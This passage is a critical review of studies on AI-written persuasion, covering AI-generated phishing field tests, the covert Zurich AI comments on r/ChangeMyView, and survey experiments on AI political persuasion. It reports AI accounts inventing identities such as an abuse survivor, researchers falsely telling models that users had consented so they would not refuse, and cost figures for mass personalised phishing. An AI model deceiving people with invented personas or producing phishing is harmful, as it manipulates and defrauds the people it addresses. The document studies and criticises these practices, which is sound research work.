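Aides may forgive an open admission more readily than a trick they uncover, which would make the estimate of recognition too high. Adding the same closing line to some of the human letters would separate the effect of the label from that of the wording. Sending a set of crude, visibly automated letters would test Kreps and Kriner's original assumption. If offices answered 14% of those, a response rate of 15.4% for GPT-3 would not be evidence that they found its letters credible.

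To measure persuasion, an audit needs an outcome beyond the reply, such as a legislator's vote. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* reports a field experiment that measured votes. An audit could randomly assign members to receive human-written letters from constituents about a coming bill, AI-written ones, or no letters. Without the group that gets no letters, equal support for the bill in the other two groups could mean that both kinds of letter persuaded members or that neither did. However, in a chamber of 100 members, with 50 in each of two groups and votes near an even split, the minimum detectable effect is about 28 percentage points, which is larger than any letter is likely to produce. Accounting for party would make smaller effects detectable, since party predicts most votes, but the researchers would probably still have to combine many bills and chambers.

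Public statements might be a more sensitive measure. Researchers could include an accurate but little-known fact in each letter, then search speeches and newsletters to see whether members who received it were more likely to use it. If they were, that would show that the member, or at least a speechwriter, had taken in what the letter said, although a member may use a fact to support a position they already held.

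## Field tests of AI-written phishing emails

Simulated phishing emails test whether a text can get people to act against their own interest, which a count of legislators' replies to invented constituents cannot show. Answering such a constituent's letter takes a legislator's office a minute, but an employee who follows a phishing link may give a password to a thief, and so has a reason to stop if anything looks wrong.

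These tests resemble correspondence audits. The outcome is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in the email. A server records the clicks, so nobody has to interpret replies. The main difference is that the recipients' employer usually knows about the test and often runs it as staff training.

### The experiment at TU Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They compared four kinds of email. People wrote a generic password-reset notice, and AI wrote a generic invitation to a staff survey. The other two kinds were spear phishing, meaning they were personalised using public information about each recipient. AI wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people, and a researcher with expertise in phishing wrote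 to another 100, spending seven minutes on each email.

The experiment became part of the phishing training that the university's security office already ran. A week before the first email, all staff received training material and a warning of an exercise in the following weeks. The emails went out over two weeks. The university set its spam filter to let them through, and anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise.

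| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (of delivered) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0 to 4.7 |
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4 to 11.5 |
| Personalised, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9 to 33.5 |

The intervals come from the published counts. The paper itself gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides clicks by emails sent for that group and by emails delivered for the other three. The difference is small, but it affects the ratios people quote.

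### Where "2.4 times" and "three times" come from

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, gives two different figures in its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*. At the top, it says AI-generated phishing emails are three times as effective as generic ones. Further down, it puts the click rate for personalised AI emails at 2.4 times that of generic phishing. It doesn't specify the baseline for either figure.

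The published rates can account for both. The 10.0% rate is 2.4 times the 4.1% for the human-written generic email and 2.7 times the 3.7% for the AI-written one. Czybik and colleagues describe the 2.7 in their abstract as "almost triples", and BIFOLD presumably rounded it up. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74 for all personalised emails against all generic ones, including the 100 that a person wrote. It also reports that the human-written personalised emails had 2.4 times the click rate of the AI-written ones, and BIFOLD may have picked up that 2.4 by mistake.

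All the ratios between personalised and generic emails probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because the two groups contained different kinds of employees. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, while 86% of those who got a generic email had no such information. Employees with public information seem more likely to click in general. They clicked on 5.3% of the generic emails sent to them, compared with 3.0% for everyone else.

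The researchers had anticipated this and randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive generic emails instead. Among people with public information, 10.0% of the personalised AI emails sent led to a click, compared with 5.3% of the generic ones. Personalisation therefore roughly doubled the click rate (ratio 1.9, 95% interval about 1.3 to 2.7).

BIFOLD adds that the true effect is probably larger, since staff had been trained and expected an exercise, and the models were small. The warning very likely lowered the click rates, but it may not have lowered the ratio between them. Training mostly teaches people to spot generic phishing. If the warning made staff especially wary of password-reset notices, it would have made personalisation look more effective than it is among people who haven't been warned.

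### Separating the author from the personalisation

The same random assignment makes it possible to separate whether an AI wrote the text from whether the text is about the recipient, two questions that discussions of "AI phishing" often merge. This table covers only employees with public information about them, and gives clicks as a share of emails sent.

| | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
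| Human-written | 4.7% (14 of 300) | 24.0% (24 of 100) |
| AI-written | 6.0% (18 of 300) | 10.0% (330 of 3,310) |

Personalisation raised the click rate whoever wrote the email. For the AI emails, the increase was 4 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 7.

The generic AI email had no detectable advantage over the human one. It did slightly better in this table but slightly worse across all 4,331 people who got a generic email, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The comparison is also a poor test of authorship, because there was only one email of each kind, and a password-reset notice and a survey invitation differ in much more than who wrote them.

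Another problem is that the AI's generic email was delivered to 80% of its addresses and the human one to 89%. Something about the emails or their senders probably caused the difference. Czybik and colleagues point out that some addresses may have been inactive, but random assignment should have spread those evenly.

Among personalised emails, the human-written ones did better than the AI-written ones by about 14 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 22. Czybik and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems unjustified, because the human-written emails came from one researcher who spent seven minutes on each, and a stronger model might do better. The researchers used small models, run on their own hardware, that were far behind the best models of late 2026.

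The advantage of AI was its low cost. At seven minutes an email, the researcher would need nearly 390 hours to write to 3,310 people. The AI emails cost about $120 for 4,010 people, or 3 cents each, though elsewhere the paper gives $150 for 3,310, which is closer to 5 cents. At 3 cents an email, each click cost about 30 cents, while each click on the human-written emails took half an hour of an expert's time. The human writer would still have been the better choice for an attacker targeting one particular person, at least in this experiment, but not for one willing to target anyone in a large organisation.

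More information about a recipient didn't make the AI emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by the length of the AI's profile of them. The click rates among delivered emails were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. The researchers think longer profiles led to vaguer emails. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence, such as senior academics, are used to unsolicited invitations. But people with the longest profiles weren't noticeably more careful about generic emails, clicking on 5.5% of them, the same as people with the shortest profiles. Personalisation added only 0.8 percentage points to the click rate of the group with the longest profiles.

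### Two earlier comparisons with human writers

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. They tested 9,129 employees of a large American public university with emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. A communications professional and OpenAI's GPT-4 each wrote one email on each of three subjects. The researchers then lightly edited the human emails to match the AI ones in apparent sender, subject, urgency and personalisation.

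| Subject | Human: clicked | AI: clicked | Human: entered data | AI: entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

People clicked on AI emails more often than human ones, by 1.2 percentage points overall. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.5 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the eclipse emails. On the other two subjects combined, people clicked on 13.1% of the human emails and 13.0% of the AI ones.

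Even with more than 4,400 people per author, this is not strong evidence that the two write equally well, because it rests on only three pairs of emails. The AI's lead varied from −0.3 to 3.7 points across the pairs. If we treat the three pairs as a sample of what each author might have written, the interval for the AI's lead widens to about −4 to 7 points.

The apparent sender and subject affected clicks far more than the author did. Emails posing as requests from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as job offers, whoever wrote them.

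The second comparison is an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, run with 101 volunteers in 2024 and published in a journal in February 2026. Emails from human experts and fully automated AI emails both had click rates of 54%, against 12% for a generic control email. AI emails that people had checked and sometimes edited had a click rate of 56%. The groups were small. Also, only the AI emails were tailored to individual recipients, so the experiment doesn't show how AI and human experts would compare with equal personalisation.

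The human baseline had another flaw. According to the journal version, a formatting error affected the link in 11 of the 24 emails written by human experts. Eight of the 11 recipients of those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. Chance could easily produce that difference, but excluding the faulty emails would have lowered the human click rate from 54% to 38%, and the main result would have been that AI outperformed the experts.

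Heiding and colleagues present their result as rapid progress, because an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found AI well behind. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) reports that the earlier experiment had 112 participants and recorded click rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for emails that people wrote by an established method, and 62% for a combination of the two. Between the experiments, the click rate for AI-written emails rose from 37% to 54%, while the rate for human-written emails fell from 74% to 54%. People surely didn't get worse at writing phishing emails in a year, so differences in the participants and the emails must account for much of that fall. They could account for much of the AI's rise too.

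### Why click rates don't carry over between studies

Headline click rates for AI-written phishing emails range from 4% to 56%, but they are hard to compare because the studies differ in nearly every respect that affects whether people click.

| Study | Recipients | What they had been told | Spam filters | Human baseline | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 employees | Regular phishing tests take place | Bypassed | Three emails, matched to the AI's | 10.9% | 12.2% |
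| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | To expect targeted marketing emails | Normal | One email for the whole group | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 7,741 employees in all | A phishing exercise is coming | Bypassed | One password-reset notice | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | As above | As above | Bypassed | 100 individual emails | 24.2% | 10.4% |

Recruitment probably matters most. The volunteers had signed up for a study for $5, had given their field of work, and knew they would get emails based on it, so they had reason to expect a message about research in their field. A university's whole staff, by contrast, includes people who are on leave or rarely read their work email. Even among the volunteers, only 60 of 101 showed any sign of activity, which Heiding and colleagues suggest could mean that the true click rates were higher. Some volunteers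 may never have seen the email, but the researchers counted anyone who clicked as active, so dividing clicks by active participants would automatically inflate the rate.

Spam filtering also differed, since both universities that tested their own staff let the emails bypass their filters. This may have made little difference at Braunschweig, where the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it, but other filters may perform differently.

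The human baselines also differed between studies. AI matched the human in two of these studies but did much worse in the Braunschweig comparison of personalised emails, the only one where the human writer also tailored each email to its recipient. Czybik and colleagues also cite a test by Weinz and others on 36,699 people, in which click rates for AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That result is little evidence of whether those emails were better than the ones in Braunschweig.

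### What a click shows about deception and loss

A click on a phishing email is better evidence of deception than a legislator's reply. A legislator may reply out of courtesy to a constituent, but most people who click on a password-reset notice probably believe, at least for a moment, that the request is genuine.

An employee can click on a link in a phishing email without believing that a person wrote it. Staff expect password notices and survey invitations to be automated, and an employee who knew that AI had drafted an email from the personnel department might still click. Phishing experiments therefore test whether a request seems legitimate and don't show that the text passes as human, which was the claim at issue with the GPT-3 letters.

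Some people also click in spite of their doubts. In its advance notice, the university in Braunschweig asked staff not to click even if they suspected that an email was part of the exercise, which suggests that it expected some of them to. Afterwards, 19 people who had clicked on a personalised AI email answered whether they had suspected something was wrong, and on average they leaned towards yes. Hindsight may have affected their answers, as it may have for the legislators who wrote back about the GPT-3 letters. In the American experiment, 34 of the 463 people who had entered data filled in a questionnaire, and only one said they had not checked the email for signs of fraud. Many had trusted it because it came from an internal address.

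Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone has been harmed. Among these studies, only Bethany and colleagues measured whether people then typed information into the page behind the link. Of the 1,052 employees who clicked, 44% did, and the share was practically the same for human and AI emails. It varied more by subject, with half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request entering data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Click rates may therefore understate how much more dangerous some emails are than others. Even a stolen password may be useless to an attacker if the account requires a second form of identification.

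Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate in the literature of how often a click leads to financial loss. In their economic model, they substituted figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable depends on such figures, so it deserves much less confidence than the click rates do.

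### Asking people what they would do

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, used no deception. They recruited 180 American workers online, told them they would see simulated phishing, and showed each of them AI-written emails with varying amounts of detail about their own job. For each email, participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it.

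Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also used their name, job, responsibilities and a colleague's name. Personalisation had the same direction of effect in the Braunschweig result, but these rates are far higher than the 10% of staff there who actually clicked on a personalised AI email, even though the participants knew that every message was phishing. One reason may be that the survey made them consider each email, whereas most people probably ignore an unexpected email in a full inbox. An imaginary click also carries no risk. Francia and colleagues state that they did not measure clicking behaviour.

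Unlike the server logs, the survey recorded why participants found emails convincing or suspicious. Details that fitted a participant's work made an email more convincing, while wrong or vague ones revealed it as phishing. One participant received a request to bring lesson plans but doesn't write any. These responses fit the Braunschweig researchers' suspicion that vague emails explain the low click rate among people with long profiles, although neither study tested the explanation directly.

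### Who agreed to the deception

Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly because a field test would have meant sending deceptive emails about real coworkers and projects to real workplaces. Researchers who ran field tests authorised them in different ways.

Heiding and colleagues got each volunteer's consent to receive emails that drew on information the volunteer had provided, but did not say that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. A university ethics board approved this incomplete disclosure in advance. The researchers gave everyone a full explanation afterwards and report that nobody complained.

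The 9,129 American employees were not asked for consent. Their university already ran monthly phishing tests, and its ethics board decided that the study did not need the board's oversight. A committee with members from human resources, legal affairs and other departments approved the emails. The researchers saw only anonymised data, but the university knew who had failed. If employees entered data, it enrolled them in further training and notified their managers if they didn't complete it.

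At Braunschweig, neither the university nor the researchers' own institution had an American-style ethics board. Both institutions' data protection officers approved the study, as did the university's administration and its staff council, which employees elect to represent them. The council agreed to a study with no opt-out, on condition that clicks remained anonymous so that no one could be punished for them. Anonymity also meant that people could not withdraw afterwards, because deleting someone's data would have required a record of who had clicked. The researchers reviewed every email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate.

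Czybik and colleagues argue that the experiment added little risk, since the staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway. This is convincing for the generic emails but less so for the personalised ones, which required the researchers to compile profiles of about 4,000 employees. They kept the profiles on their own servers and promised to delete them after the study. They also warn against using their arrangement as a general template. It depended on an employer with an existing training programme and on elected representatives who could agree on the recipients' behalf. Outside work, people who receive messages from strangers usually have neither.

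## The undisclosed AI comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit itself. They counted how often the person they were replying to publicly acknowledged a change of view. They summarised their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, but dropped their plans to publish after a public outcry. They have kept their names secret.

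### What a delta records

The forum has nearly four million members. A user posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards the reply a delta (∆), a public mark that the forum counts.

A delta is a more direct sign of persuasion than a legislator's reply, because the poster is saying that the argument had some effect, but that effect may be small. The researchers reprint a discussion in which a poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. The poster gave one delta with thanks for raising factors they had ignored, which does not amount to giving up the proposal. A delta is also a courtesy to a stranger who has made an effort, on a forum where people want to look open-minded. The researchers did not question posters later, so nobody knows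 how many of the changes lasted.

### Three kinds of AI comment

A program first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models lacked. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and reading difficulty.

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
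- In the community-aligned condition, the writer was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised comments. For every post, the system produced 16 drafts, and a judge model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it went up, and comments went up between 10 minutes and three hours after the system had processed the post.

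The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded 583 of them, or 55%, because someone had since deleted the post, which left 478.

| Comments | Delta rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23 |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5 to 14 |
| Human | 2.7% | 2 to 3 |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and news reports repeated the figure. The rates give ratios of 3.3 to 6.7, but the researchers randomized only among the three AI conditions, so the random assignment supports comparisons among those conditions but not with human commenters.

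### Comparing the AI conditions

Personalised comments earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, the 95% interval is roughly −7 to 9.5 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. In the phishing test at TU Braunschweig, personalisation raised the click rate of AI emails by about 4 points. The Reddit experiment would very probably have failed to detect an effect of that size, so it doesn't show that personalisation is useless.

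The poster's traits might add little here because people who post on r/ChangeMyView already explain what they think and why. A "generic" comment answers those reasons, so it is already tailored to the poster in the way that probably matters most.

The community-aligned comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones and about 9 points worse than the personalised ones. The same rough calculation gives *p*-values of about 0.04 and 0.02. Neither passes a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, although the second comes very close. Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because this condition changed both the training and the mix of models.

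All of these comparisons also exclude deleted posts. Most deletions presumably came after the AI had commented, so the comments could have influenced which posts survived. A poster who felt beaten in an argument might delete the whole discussion. Comparing only the surviving posts would then be the same mistake as judging the friendliness of replies only among legislators who replied. A count of the discarded posts in each condition would have helped readers check for this, but the extended abstract gives only the total.

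### Were the comments really three to six times as persuasive?

The human rate of 2.7% looks about right. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments that also uses deltas as a proxy for persuasion, 2.3% of the comments in a hand-annotated sample from the forum had earned one. But the human rate averages low-effort comments together with serious ones. Suppose a post draws 40 direct replies and its author awards one delta. If 30 of the replies are one-liners or repeat earlier replies, the delta rate is 2.5% overall and 10% for the ten serious ones. The AI never wrote one-liners. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of its comments, which the moderators later released with Reddit's permission, and found that half were between 200 and 256 words long.

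The researchers partly answered this objection by also ranking the AI against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments had a higher delta rate than 99% of those users, and than 98% of a group of experts who had previously earned at least 30 deltas. A rate based on 30 comments depends heavily on luck, which spreads users' rates out and, if anything, makes a very high rank harder to reach. These rankings are the best evidence in the abstract that the AI was unusually good at earning deltas. They also show that the average comment is a weak benchmark, since about a quarter of the experts did better than the community-aligned AI, whose rate was more than three times the human average.

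Replying quickly could also have helped, because a poster is more likely to read an early reply. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for how soon after the post each comment appeared.

The discarded posts are a more serious problem for the ratio. If moderators tend to remove posts whose authors never engage with the replies, the remaining posts come from people who are easier to persuade. The published rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts the researchers kept. Even if the 583 discarded posts had produced none, the AI's overall rate would have been 6.6%, or 2.4 times the human rate.

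Some deltas came from outside the 478 analyzed comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in total, a rate of 7.7%. Subtracting the analyzed comments leaves about 1,300 comments and 67 deltas, or roughly 5%. That is about a third of the rate on the posts the researchers kept. The two sources may count differently, and some of the extra comments may have been follow-ups or invisible to other users, so 5% is probably too low for a fair comparison. Still, the gap suggests that the choice of posts raised the headline figures considerably. How much that choice distorts the ratio depends on whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts, which the abstract doesn't specify.

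The objection that each comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts seems weaker. A model did the choosing, so a real campaign could do the same for very little money, and human commenters can revise their drafts too. But the selection does mean that the result applies to the whole system, not to what a person would get by asking a chatbot once.

The most useful addition would have been a condition in which paid writers answered randomly chosen posts, with the same time limits and from similarly new accounts. A group of posts with no AI comment would also have helped. An AI comment that makes an obvious point first may receive a delta that a human commenter would have earned an hour later with the same point. The AI's delta rate would then be high even if the forum's users changed their views no more often than before.

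The abstract makes the stronger claim that the personalised AI's rank approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. The rank can't support this claim, because it only compares the AI with Reddit commenters on a forum where people ask to have their views challenged.

### Invented lives

Many of the comments described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints several, including comments from accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape at 15, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a domestic violence shelter worker.

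Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the released comments claimed a personal or professional identity and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. They read earlier research as showing that most human arguments on the forum make no claim to authority of any kind. They used a language model to label the comments, then checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. They also count disagreement, which appeared in 93.3% of the comments, among the AI's distinguishing marks. Disagreement does less to distinguish the AI, because the forum requires direct replies to disagree.

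The researchers' prompt allowed these inventions. It forbade lying about facts and real events but let the model make up a persona and share its past experiences. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the prompt in a blog post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). He at first objected to the dishonesty, and two days later added that it might undermine the comparison with people altogether. Debaters who can invent whatever life story suits the argument may beat those who can't, whether they are human or AI.

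The human baseline surely includes some commenters who lie about themselves too, since the forum is anonymous. But few of them could claim to be a rape survivor in one discussion and an expert witness to something else in the next. The experiment can't show how much the personas helped, because the researchers didn't vary whether the AI was allowed to use them. Nor can anyone estimate this reliably from the released comments, because the archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, and topics that invite a personal story may also be ones on which posters give more deltas.

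### Who noticed

The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. That silence is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, for the same reasons that apply to legislators' offices. Reddit's own systems, however, shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, while the other 13 stayed active, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, a Washington Post report.

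Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that a Reddit spokesperson later said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. This is consistent with Reddit's statement that it hadn't known about the experiment, since its systems can flag an account as inauthentic without revealing who is behind it. The systems may have reacted to the behaviour of new accounts rather than to the writing. The study's abstract suggests that networks of AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities, but it doesn't mention that the experiment lost nearly two-thirds of its accounts.

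### From ethics review to legal demands

The researchers submitted the project to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", Research Live reports. Its non-binding advice was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead on a forum that bans undisclosed AI comments, disclosed the experiment only after collecting their data, and wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a further review, according to The Decoder.

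The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They had also filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication, arguing that a published paper would encourage others to run similar experiments on online communities.

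Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the university's first response from the moderators' post. The ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator, but it judged the risks minimal and the findings important enough that suppressing them would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum, which can't serve its purpose if users suspect they are arguing with bots.

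On 28 April Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Two days later the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also said the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers offered "our full and deeply felt apology" and promised never to use the data again.

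The university then distanced itself from the experiment, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. If the lead researcher had already left, it is hard to see what a formal warning was meant to achieve, unless the principal investigator was someone else. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

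As of December 2026, the findings of the university's internal inquiry do not seem to be public, and neither does any lawsuit or settlement over Reddit's demands. No journal has published the experiment's results, though copies of the abstract are easy to find.

### The case for running it

The researchers had a serious argument for not disclosing the experiment. Participants in most earlier studies of AI persuasion knew about the research, but a real manipulator gives no warning. They thought only an experiment on unaware people could show what such a manipulator might achieve. They also chose a relatively mild setting, since everyone they addressed had asked for counterarguments, and their 10 to 15 posts a day were a tiny part of the forum's 7,000.

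The moderators replied that researchers could study the question without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method can compare the quality of arguments, but it can't show whether the person who holds an opinion will change it, so it doesn't fully answer the researchers.

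Their safeguards are harder to defend. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, although the researchers wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions" (in a reply quoted in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database). A researcher had supposedly read both that comment and the one from the invented rape survivor before they were posted. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, probably so that the models wouldn't refuse.

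Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, took a middle position in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She accepts that some studies can't ask for consent, but for this one she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing afterwards that let people withdraw their data. She thinks the trauma therapist persona probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits that she might not have foreseen it had she been on the committee.

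Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but that he thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, criticised the study's scientific quality more harshly, telling Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." He has a point, given the study's design. The researchers justified deceiving people by saying they needed to see how persuasive AI is in ordinary use, but they compared it with human comments that they had neither commissioned nor randomised. Adding human writers to the same experiment would have cost some money but required no further deception about AI.

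## Survey experiments on AI persuasion compared with effects in ordinary use

The Reddit researchers kept their experiment secret because people in most studies of AI persuasion know they are taking part in one. Those studies, mostly survey experiments, still supply most of the evidence that AI can change minds. They have large samples, proper random assignment and big effects, but it is doubtful whether their results hold for other people, settings, messages and times (their external validity).

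In 2026, three political scientists compared AI persuasion in everyday use with the kind measured in survey experiments. They gave thousands of voters a chatbot for everyday use and, for some of them, had it covertly argue against their views for eight weeks. Others had a single openly persuasive conversation, as in a survey experiment. The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

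### What the strongest survey experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants toward one side, and covered 707 issues in all. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points on average. A month after their first study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

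Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. The reported ratios imply that these messages moved people about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in which AI-written messages also changed people's views, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. A letter can therefore persuade without any back-and-forth if the recipient reads it.

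Views of presidential candidates were harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards the two groups' preferences were 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of about 10 points.

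Everyone in the election experiments talked to a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates, so each of these figures is the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions. If the two chatbots in each country were equally effective, each moved people by half the difference, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points, which seems to be the whole American difference rather than half of it. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, describes the result as "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, though larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

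Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and this one did include a control chatbot. Compared with the control group, strong opponents moved nearly 15 points towards legalisation and strong supporters moved nearly 6 points away from it. Each group had only about 50 strong opponents, so the first effect could plausibly be as small as 6 points or as large as 24.

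All of these results are about stated opinions, but in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something neutral.

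The human baseline in these experiments has also become stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It reports that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### A null result for AI-written letters

Not every survey experiment finds that AI-written messages change policy views or behavior. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two scenarios for 2050, one with limited climate action and one with strong action. Some parents read a factual report, some read an AI-written letter framed as coming from a person living in 2050, and some read one framed as coming from their own child, using the child's name and age. The letters made parents more concerned for future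 generations, but the researchers detected no effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a $0.50 bonus to a reforestation charity.

The letter was compared with a report that described the same two futures, so the result suggests that turning a report into a letter adds little. It does not show whether either one persuades people more than reading nothing. The donation result is also imprecise. Parents who got their future child's letter donated 4 percentage points more often than those who got the report, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10.

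A less obvious problem is that the researchers, as planned, analysed only parents who opened both scenarios, which left 1,654 of 2,422. Of these, 659 had been assigned the report, 515 the stranger's letter and 480 their child's letter. If the groups had started out equal in size, the analysis kept 82% of parents assigned the report but only 59% of those assigned their child's letter. Dropping the others undoes the randomisation, as in the legislative audits where researchers graded only the replies they received.

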